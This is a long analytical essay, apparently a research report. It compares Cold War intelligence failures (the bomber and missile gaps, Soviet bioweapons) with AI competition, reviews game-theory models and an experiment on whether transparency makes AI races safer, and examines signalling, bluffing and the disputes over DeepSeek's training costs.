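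The United States was much better at detecting the test than at predicting it. On 3 September an American weather plane collected radioactive particles over the northern Pacific. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. American officials sent up more planes, had two laboratories analyse the samples, checked rainwater and consulted the British before they concluded that the alert was real.

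The CIA's director told Congress that his agency's estimate of when the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb had been wrong by only "a few months". That is roughly fair for the earliest date the agency had thought possible, but the date it had thought most probable was wrong by almost four years. Burr describes the test as one stimulus for NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. The Soviet leaders had kept the test secret to avoid such a reaction.

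### The bomber gap

In April 1955, American observers in Moscow saw as many as ten new Soviet heavy bombers flying together in rehearsal for a parade. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955) shows that officials concluded from this that the bomber programme was substantially further ahead than they had thought. At an air display that summer, apparently the same ten planes flew past several times in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts then allowed for aircraft that were out of service and assumed a total of up to 40, as the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains, although the ten were probably all that existed.

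For the next two years, American estimates showed the Soviet Union pulling ahead, and Congress voted extra money for bombers. Photographs helped to correct the error. In the summer of 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed nine bomber bases. None of the new planes were at these bases, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. The planes might have been elsewhere, and estimates did not come close to the truth until 1958. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 of these bombers and concentrated on missiles.

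### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and soon afterwards launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country was mass-producing the missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter released in 2011, records that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact in a paper that June. The table compares the number of Soviet launchers that American agencies forecast in early 1960 with the actual number.

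| Date | Actual | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts knew that the Soviet Union was still testing its first missile, the SS-6, and assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was huge and needed fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

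There were already reasons to suspect that the force was small. A panel of experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959, but it carried out only 25. In 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Analysts also calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require half a million construction workers, but found no sign of such an effort.

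The Air Force replied that the searchers had missed the sites. Nobody could easily disprove this, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that was on its way to look at suspected launch sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

The Corona satellites returned their first usable photographs in August 1960. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. In June 1961 American analysts still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. In September they cut this to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a national estimate that the State Department later published. That was still too high. They also lowered their forecast for mid-1963 to between 75 and 125, and the true figure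 was 91. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250.

John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap, and in early 1961 he expanded the American missile programmes while estimates of Soviet missiles were still too high. Khrushchev had therefore helped to provoke a build-up that he could not match. Many historians think this weakness was one of his reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

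### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of germ weapons but created no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty but had little idea how large the programme was.

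In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The truth came mainly from people who had worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute within the programme's Biopreparat organisation, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the tanks for growing germs, which were indoors and looked much like those in a vaccine factory.

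The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 and did not return to them, so in this case the secret Soviet programme did not provoke an American build-up. Soviet scientists nevertheless believed they were in a race. Alibek later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after visiting their former weapons sites in 1991.

### Why the estimates were wrong

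Analysts often assumed that the rival would reason as they did. This could make the rival look stronger than it was, as with the German bomb, or weaker, as when the captured German physicists doubted the news from Hiroshima. American experience was a good guide to what a large missile force would physically require, because Soviet builders also had to pour concrete and lay railway lines, but a poor guide to whether Soviet leaders would want one. Analysts can probably rely on comparisons with their own country's programme more when working out what a rival needs than when predicting what it will choose.

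Some institutions benefited from alarm about Soviet weapons. The US Air Force, which operated the bombers and most of the long-range missiles, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In June 1961 they estimated that the Soviet Union had only "a few" launchers, while the Air Force said at least 120. The Army and Navy were right, although they had as much at stake as the Air Force. Self-interest also can't explain the whole missile gap, because even the lowest joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high.

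In 1909 the Admiralty tried to allow for its sources' financial interests, though not very consistently. It distrusted H. H. Mulliner, who ran an arms company and warned that Krupp was expanding, because he stood to profit from British orders, but it trusted Dawson, a former naval officer whose company also stood to profit. Both men were right about what Krupp was doing, but the Admiralty later drew the wrong conclusions from the facts.

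Soviet bluffing contributed to both the bomber gap and the missile gap. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls such displays "deterrence on the cheap", although the American response eventually made them expensive for the Soviet Union. Past deception can also make the truth hard to believe. In March 1909 the German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, correctly said that the two ships would not be ready early. But he had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and the British had just discovered that he had.

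The accuracy of the estimates also depended on what analysts were judging. Once they had good photographs, they could count missile launchers fairly well and forecast the number two years ahead. The Admiralty also knew German shipyards well, but it misjudged how fast they would work. Analysts did worst when judging research. The analysts of 1949 had accurate reports from inside a supplier and still did not believe them.

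### How far AI resembles these cases

Satellites can find and count most large data centres, as they can missile sites. But observers could easily repeat the mistake of 1909. They might see a rival begin a data centre early and assume that it will open early, even though a shortage of chips or transformers could delay it, just as late armour plate delayed German ships. Many institutions also gain from alarm, including companies that want investment or lighter regulation and agencies that want larger budgets.

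AI differs from missiles because software can be copied. The Soviet Union had to build every missile, so four launchers meant a very small force. An AI developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, and can move those chips from serving customers to doing research without any change visible to a satellite. A rival that looked far behind could also steal the leader's weights and have them within a day.

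Most of the leading AI developers are private companies, which can change their plans in a week without telling anybody. Germany, by contrast, set out its naval programme in published laws, which is how Britain knew that the two contracts were early. But companies have to show customers and investors more than a weapons laboratory would show anyone. Companies lack some of the means that states used to correct their errors. In 1961 the American government had satellites, a spy in Moscow and several agencies arguing over the evidence. A company that overestimates its competitor may have only a few analysts, whose managers may already want to go faster.

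The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. The missile gap lasted about four years, from the first Soviet ICBM test to the revised estimate of September 1961. Britain could watch a German battleship under construction for three years and still have time to respond. AI developers replace their models within months, so an error that took four years to correct would outlast several generations of them. In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, a lead of six months decides the outcome, but even the earliest date considered possible for the Soviet bomb was wrong by about ten months. If leads in AI are as short and as important as some people believe, estimates this rough could not show who was ahead.

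AI development may also produce nothing like the radioactive particles that revealed the Soviet nuclear test. In this respect it is closer to biological weapons, which the Soviet Union hid behind civilian work until insiders described them. But a large AI project should be easier to find than a germ programme because of the chips it needs.

Historians have good reasons to distrust lessons drawn from one case. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to American officials, advised them to list the differences as well as the similarities before relying on an analogy. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) says it is misleading to call that rivalry the prototype of modern arms races, as people often do.

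Historians' understanding of a case can change. Lloyd George, the British finance minister in 1909, dismissed the reports about German ships as "contractors' gossip", and many historians later assumed that the evidence was flimsy. If they were right, states needed better intelligence. After Seligmann's work in the archives, the case instead shows that accurate intelligence can still lead to a false forecast. The causes of the 1949 failure are also disputed. Steury reports one CIA scientist's view that the analysts were arrogant, but suggests that they may have been unused to informants' reports, or too busy with crises in Berlin and Italy to give the Soviet bomb much attention.

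These cases cannot show how often such estimates fail, either, because historians write more about failures than about successes. In June 1961, American analysts were still greatly overestimating the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles, but they hardly had to change their estimate of medium-range missile launchers when new evidence arrived that summer. They had estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 of these launchers, with most of the missiles aimed at Europe.

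## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Better intelligence would have corrected most of these estimates, but it might not have made the rivalries safer. A developer that discovers it is far ahead can slow down and test its system properly without losing its lead, but one that discovers a rival close behind may skip the tests. Since 2013 researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice. Their conclusions differ, mainly because some deal with knowing how capable a rival is and others with knowing whether it is slowing down.

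### A race that rewards cutting corners

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

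Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The maximum capability, μ, affects how much cutting corners can help a team. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 3 on average, so a weak team that gains 1 point by abandoning every precaution will usually still lose.

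Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for three cases, in which each team knows no one's capability (not even its own), only its own, or everyone's.

If nobody knows anything, all the teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so its expected gain is εes/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium these two amounts are equal, so s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

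In the paper's model, if every team's capability is public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety below the leader's by the size of the gap. Winning is then worth s − gap to the second team, where s is the leader's safety, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = gap/e. If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake it, so the leader chooses gap/e, or 1 if that is lower.

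A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1), again with a limit of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones.

### Which knowledge does the harm?

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas and graphs but no worked example. The simplest case to calculate has two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1.

If neither team knows either team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, so the probability of disaster is 1/2. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the gap between them. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so the average probability of disaster is 2/3. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level to half that number, and the more capable team wins. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety level averages 1/3,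 and the average probability of disaster is again 2/3.

In this case, all of the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Also learning the rival's capability makes no difference on average, though it can make a large difference in a particular race. A leader with a capability of 0.9 that does not know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.45, and the probability of disaster is 55%. If both teams learn each other's capability, that probability rises to 90% when the rival's capability is 0.8 and falls to 20% when it is 0.1. This knowledge makes the leader safer whenever the rival is less than half as capable as the leader, which happens half the time.

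Self-knowledge is so harmful because a team that knows it is weak makes deep cuts in its precautions, as it has little chance of winning otherwise. This brings its score close to those of stronger teams, so they cut precautions too. Even a team that knows it has the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 1/2, the same as it would choose if it knew nothing about capabilities.

The balance changes with μ and e. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and shows the probability of disaster.

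| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capability matters more, as in the second row, knowing the rival's capability adds to the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, a very risky AI wins only when both teams are weak. If they know both, it wins whenever the teams are close in capability, which happens more often. When enmity is lower, as in the third row, knowing the rival's capability reduces the danger. The second team minds losing less, so the leader can be safer without tempting it to overtake. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety if capabilities are public, up to the limit of 1, but raises it by only a third if they are private.

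The abstract's conclusion that danger grows with what teams know about each other is therefore too sweeping. The formulas show that complete ignorance is safest, but few AI developers are now in that position. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption of complete ignorance in 2013 by arguing that organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers still don't know how far they are from superintelligence, but they test their own models constantly. The realistic comparison is between the last two columns of the table, and it gives no general reason to avoid watching a rival.

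Information also matters less in a crowded race. With five teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 80% if the teams know nothing and 83% with either kind of knowledge. Other features of the competition, such as market size, may matter more. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms in a large enough market race for AGI even though its expected value to them is negative.

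### How luck changes the answer

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, but research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but limit it to two states and let luck affect the result. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

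Disclosure has two opposite effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the stronger one will probably win anyway. States that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically, because a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger in most races, so public knowledge of both capabilities is usually safer than each state knowing only its own. The second effect is stronger only if the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition when m reaches 6.

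Decisiveness has this effect because it changes how much two closely matched states can gain by lowering their safety. If they are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 65% when m is 6, but only to 52% when m is 1. Few governments would accept a tenth more risk of catastrophe for a two-point better chance of winning. States that know they are level therefore become much safer as luck matters more, but states that know only their own capability respond less. A weak state in that position can't tell whether its rival is just ahead or far ahead, so it keeps taking risks in case the race is close.

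If luck plays no part, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. Their formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in the plotted example, whether knowledge is private or public. In that example, then, openness noticeably raises the risk only in races that are decisive but still involve some luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser can affect the risk, for instance by running dangerous tests before the race ends. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know, because each suffers only part of the harm from its own carelessness. AI developers are probably in this position, since several train and use powerful systems at the same time.

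The paper's historical examples are suggestive but don't test the model. The United States hurried its satellite programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and had a satellite in orbit within four months. This fits the prediction that a public demonstration will intensify a race between close rivals. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, which fits the prediction that secrecy between close rivals is safer. But South Africa had no neighbour with a similar programme, so it had nobody nearby to race.

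The atomic bomb is meant to show the effect of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and the project had become secretive and more willing to take risks. But by then the United States was also at war with Germany, which would explain the hurry even if the model were wrong.

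Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. It is high if extra computing power reliably produces better systems, because a developer can then be confident that a small lead will last, and low if the next advance depends on an idea that anyone might have. Developers' beliefs about decisiveness may matter more than its true level. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress could persuade states to cut corners on safety in a race that will be decided largely by luck.

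### Seeing a rival stop

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once and never sees what the other chose, so neither can slow down and wait to see whether its rival does the same. Real developers can, and some say they would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

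*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. Further progress by the more advanced firm carries a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

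If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology can advance only to the point where a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to stay at its current level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, facing the same calculation, stop too, so neither has any reason to go further.

The limit may still be dangerously high. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, the limit is about 1.0 units of progress if the two firms always split the market equally, which implies a 22% chance of disaster by that point. If a better product wins a larger share of the market, the limit rises to about 3.5 units, and the implied chance of disaster by that point rises to 78%. Both cases assume that each firm sees the other's progress perfectly, so a race can carry a high risk of disaster even if good information eventually stops it.

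A race is more dangerous when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses business until its rival notices, and still faces the risk that its rival creates. If the average delay is too long, it's never worth stopping first, and both firms may race until disaster is certain. If the delay is short enough, and profits and risk meet certain conditions, both firms always stop eventually. But each would prefer to stop second, so they wait for each other and overshoot the limit by an amount that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

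Faster information can also make a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh consider a simplified race in which each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race to disaster. If it is weak, rational firms will probably both stop, and in between, either outcome is possible. In that range, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to find out, and if both firms wait, neither stops. If monitoring improves further, a firm loses so little by stopping first that both are again willing to do so.

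### Seeing it in time

The assumption that a firm can never restart makes stopping first look like a big disadvantage. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the other 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, drops that assumption. In its model, firms can change speed at any time, and safety research advances steadily at less than their full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research, so the firms can avoid all risk by keeping pace with it. As in the example of the six-month lag, a firm can secretly speed up and gain ground before its rival sees the new capabilities.

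A pact to go slowly holds if the threat of a future race outweighs what a firm gains by cheating undetected. When one firm sees that the other has cheated, it races too, and both then face a growing danger. Fudenberg and Koh derive the longest detection lag at which this threat still deters cheating. The table below applies their formula to invented numbers. It assumes that a year of full-speed progress multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 55%, that the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and that safety research moves at half their full speed.

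| Chance of disaster per year while ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which both firms keep to the slow pace |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% | They race however short the lag |
| 18% | 14 months |
| 26% | 30 months |
| 39% or more | Any lag |

The lengths of time depend entirely on the invented numbers, but in general, the more dangerous the technology, the longer the lag a pact can survive, because firms that are frightened enough will restrain themselves without much information about each other. Transparency makes a difference when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator based at a firm could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models, though inspectors also create security risks.

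The theorem assumes that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so executives who also cared about the rest of humanity would restrain themselves more readily. But a race by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag. If each expects the other to race, both will race, however clearly they see each other's progress. Transparency allows firms to keep to a slow pace only if they also agree on one.

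### What people do when they can see their rival

People may not behave like the rational players in models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

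Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Even careful players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player has a 10% chance of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an average of about 99 points.

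Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, apparently chose Unsafe more often than the others, although one figure's caption gives the opposite result.

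The more interesting results came from looking for patterns afterwards, so they need confirmation. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. But the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance under the preregistered form of analysis, which allows for differences between pairs.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to choose it again.

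The experiment also can't show whether information makes a race safer, because every player could always see the opponent's last move, points, accumulated risk and position. Hiding these from half of the pairs would have tested this directly. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everybody. The results give some support to the idea that people who see a rival taking risks will take risks too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threat of that reaction keeps both firms slow, but in the experiment the reaction seems to have spread risk-taking instead.

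### Why the models disagree

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know they are almost level are in the worst possible position. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms that are exactly level and can see each other may be able to avoid all risk indefinitely. The firms know no more than the teams do. The results differ because the firms can observe each other's choices and respond, whereas the teams choose once and cannot reward restraint.

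Ordinary competition between AI companies, with its frequent releases, is better modelled as a series of repeated choices than as a one-off contest, but the end of a race may not be. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that falls behind still earns something and can still react. If the leader could win a decisive strategic advantage before its rival noticed that it had sped up, the rival could not retaliate, and the threat of retaliation would no longer restrain the leader. The last few months of such a race would be closer to the one-off contest of Armstrong and colleagues, where learning that a rival is close makes the race more dangerous.

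A developer can't choose to learn only the facts that make a race safer. An informant who reports that a competitor has paused its training will probably also report how good its latest model is. News of the pause makes it easier for the developer to slow down too, but the developer may instead cut its safety tests if it learns that the competitor's model is nearly as good as its own.

All four models also assume that whatever a rival learns is true. In *Racing to Ruin*, for instance, a firm may wait a long time for the signal that its rival has stopped, but the signal is never false. This assumption fits badly with the missile gap, in which Khrushchev's bluffing helped convince the United States that it was behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile gap as a race in which capabilities were private and the United States took risks because of that belief.

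## When does it pay to mislead a rival?

A developer that knows its rivals are watching can try to influence what they see. It can exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev did with his missile force, but it may also gain by looking weaker than it is. The better choice depends mostly on what the audience can do with the information.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to conceal

A developer benefits from looking strong to people who have something to offer it. Investors want to back the likely winner, good researchers want to work there, and governments look for capable allies. Exaggerating its strength may also discourage competitors. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* cites economic models from the 1980s in which firms become discouraged when they see a rival pull ahead. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) mentions other reasons to reveal results,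 such as driving out risk-averse competitors or publishing an idea first so that nobody else can patent it.

Concealment makes more sense when the audience can copy the work, restrict it, sabotage it or work harder in response. News of a success alone can help a rival, because it shows that the problem is easier than it looked. *Dynamic R&D Competition* also cites a finding that firms compete hardest when the gap between them is small, so a developer with a narrow lead may have the most to lose from publicity.

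Boasting is more likely to backfire against a state than against a company. A start-up short of money may quit if a competitor seems far ahead, but a government that thinks its security is at stake will probably spend more, as the United States did after Sputnik.

A developer can do both by advertising its results and hiding its methods. OpenAI sold access to its reasoning model o1 and published its scores, but did not let users read the model's full reasoning. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* suggests why: a fairly small number of worked examples can turn a good ordinary model into a competent reasoning model, so o1's full reasoning would have been valuable to imitators. Telling two audiences different things about the same fact is harder. If a company tells investors that its next model will transform the economy and tells regulators that the model is nothing special, each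 group may hear what the company told the other.

Secrecy also makes exaggeration easier, because people who rely on public information have little to check a claim against. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) observes that they probably have a flawed picture of AI research.

### When should a rival believe a boast?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that a weak party lacks the resources to take, or would lose by taking. A rival has good reason to believe a costly signal, but it may still learn something from cheap talk if only some weak parties are bluffing.

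Suppose that, of 100 developers, 50 are strong and 50 are weak. A rival gives up only if it thinks the developer it faces has at least a two-thirds chance of being strong. If it hears nothing, it puts the chance at one half and carries on. Now suppose that every strong developer announces that it is strong, and some of the weak ones do too. The table shows what happens.

| Weak developers that bluff | Total claims of strength | Chance that a claim is true | Rival's response |
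|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | Gives up |
| 10 | 60 | 83% | Gives up |
| 25 | 75 | 67% | Only just gives up |
| 40 | 90 | 56% | Carries on |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | Carries on |

Bluffing works only while at most half of the weak developers do it. But if they lose nothing by bluffing, they all have a reason to try it. Soon all 50 are bluffing, nobody believes any of the claims, and the strong developers lose their influence as well.

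A penalty for bluffing can prevent this. Suppose a rival's withdrawal is worth $100 million, and a weak developer that bluffs loses an average of $20 million in lawsuits and damaged trust. The two sides can then settle into a balance in which 25 of the 50 weak developers bluff and a rival that hears a claim gives up one time in five. A bluff earns $20 million on average, which equals its average cost, so weak developers have no reason to bluff more or less often. The rival is equally willing to give up or carry on because there is a two-thirds chance that the developer making the claim is strong.

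When the penalty is raised to $50 million, half of the weak developers still bluff, but rivals now give up half of the time. Only a penalty above $100 million stops the bluffing altogether.

### Demonstrations and independent tests

A public demonstration can be a costly signal. Suppose a strong developer can solve a set of new, difficult problems in front of an audience for $5 million, but a weak one would have to spend $150 million on extra computing power to do the same. If that is more than the rival's withdrawal is worth to the weak developer, only strong developers will give the demonstration, so rivals can believe it. A rehearsed video wouldn't show that a developer is strong, because a weak one can afford it too.

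An independent test can be convincing even if it makes mistakes. If all 100 developers take a test that passes all 50 strong ones and 10 of the 50 weak ones, a developer that passes has an 83% chance of being strong. In this example, a pass is enough to make the rival give up as long as strong developers are at least twice as likely as weak ones to get one.

A strong developer might decline a test because it fears regulation or sabotage, even though declining looks like an admission of weakness. If 25 of the 50 strong developers stay silent, only 12 weak ones can falsely claim strength before rivals stop believing any such claim. Of the 63 developers that then stay silent, 25 are strong, so a rival that treats silence as weakness will be wrong about 40% of the time.

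Proof of strength may also frighten a rival into attacking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) therefore considers how a state could show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage against others. A promise alone isn't credible, since an aggressive state would make it too. The paper adapts game-theory models that political scientists built to study threats, and examines several ways to make the promise more credible. One is tying hands, in which the state arranges to suffer a penalty if it later breaks its word. Another is sunk costs, in which the state gives up something at the start that it can't recover, whatever it does later.

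### DeepSeek's costs and chips

Real cases are harder to judge than these examples because outsiders rarely know what the speaker believed. A false impression can come from deliberate deception, an honest mistake or ordinary marketing. The dispute over DeepSeek's training costs in early 2025 involved accusations of deception and much misreading.

DeepSeek (2024) stated in its technical report on the V3 model that training had taken 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It expressly excluded earlier research and experiments from this figure. But after R1, a reasoning model built on V3, surprised the markets in January 2025, many people took the roughly $6 million to be the whole cost of catching up with American developers.

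In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared this to quoting the price of one component as the price of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. They estimated its total server spending at about $1.6 billion. These estimates do not contradict DeepSeek's report that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, because a company can have 50,000 chips and use a small fraction of them for one training run.

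Epoch AI checked whether the run could have been as small as DeepSeek claimed. It multiplied the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses at a time by the 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six, the usual number of calculations per parameter per token. This gives about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which the chips could have done in the reported time at about 23% of their maximum speed. That rate is unspectacular, so Epoch found the claim plausible and the run surprisingly expensive. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

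Both calculations depend on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of training data. Anyone can check the model's size, because the weights are public, but not how much text DeepSeek used. Still, a company that wanted to hide its computing power could have left that figure out.

DeepSeek left this number out of its first paper on R1. Patel and colleagues allege that this was deliberate, because the number would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people thought. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that in September 2025 the company put the extra cost of R1 at $294,000. Epoch had estimated about $1 million, but warned that it had guessed one of the settings and might be wrong by a factor of two. DeepSeek's lower figure isn't proof of dishonesty, but peer reviewers do not normally audit an author's computers.

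Which chips DeepSeek owns is still disputed. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, American officials said in June 2025 that the company had "large volumes" of H100 chips, obtained after the United States banned their export to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, which the ban also covered. But Patel and colleagues report that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the ban, so DeepSeek had kept quiet about having A100s but had not necessarily smuggled any.

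DeepSeek had an obvious motive to say little about its chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Publishing a low training cost advertises the company's skill, while publishing a full inventory of its chips could invite an investigation or tighter controls. The evidence supports the claim that DeepSeek disclosed selectively, but not that it made up the cost of training V3.

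### Contested test scores

DeepSeek did publish benchmarks on which R1 did not lead, although Patel and colleagues also accuse it of leaving these out. Epoch counted 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave scores for both R1 and OpenAI's o1, and o1 was ahead on six. DeepSeek may still have left out other unflattering results. Epoch suspected that o1 was slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish scores that favour their own models. Such selective reporting is ordinary marketing, and competitors could test R1 for themselves.

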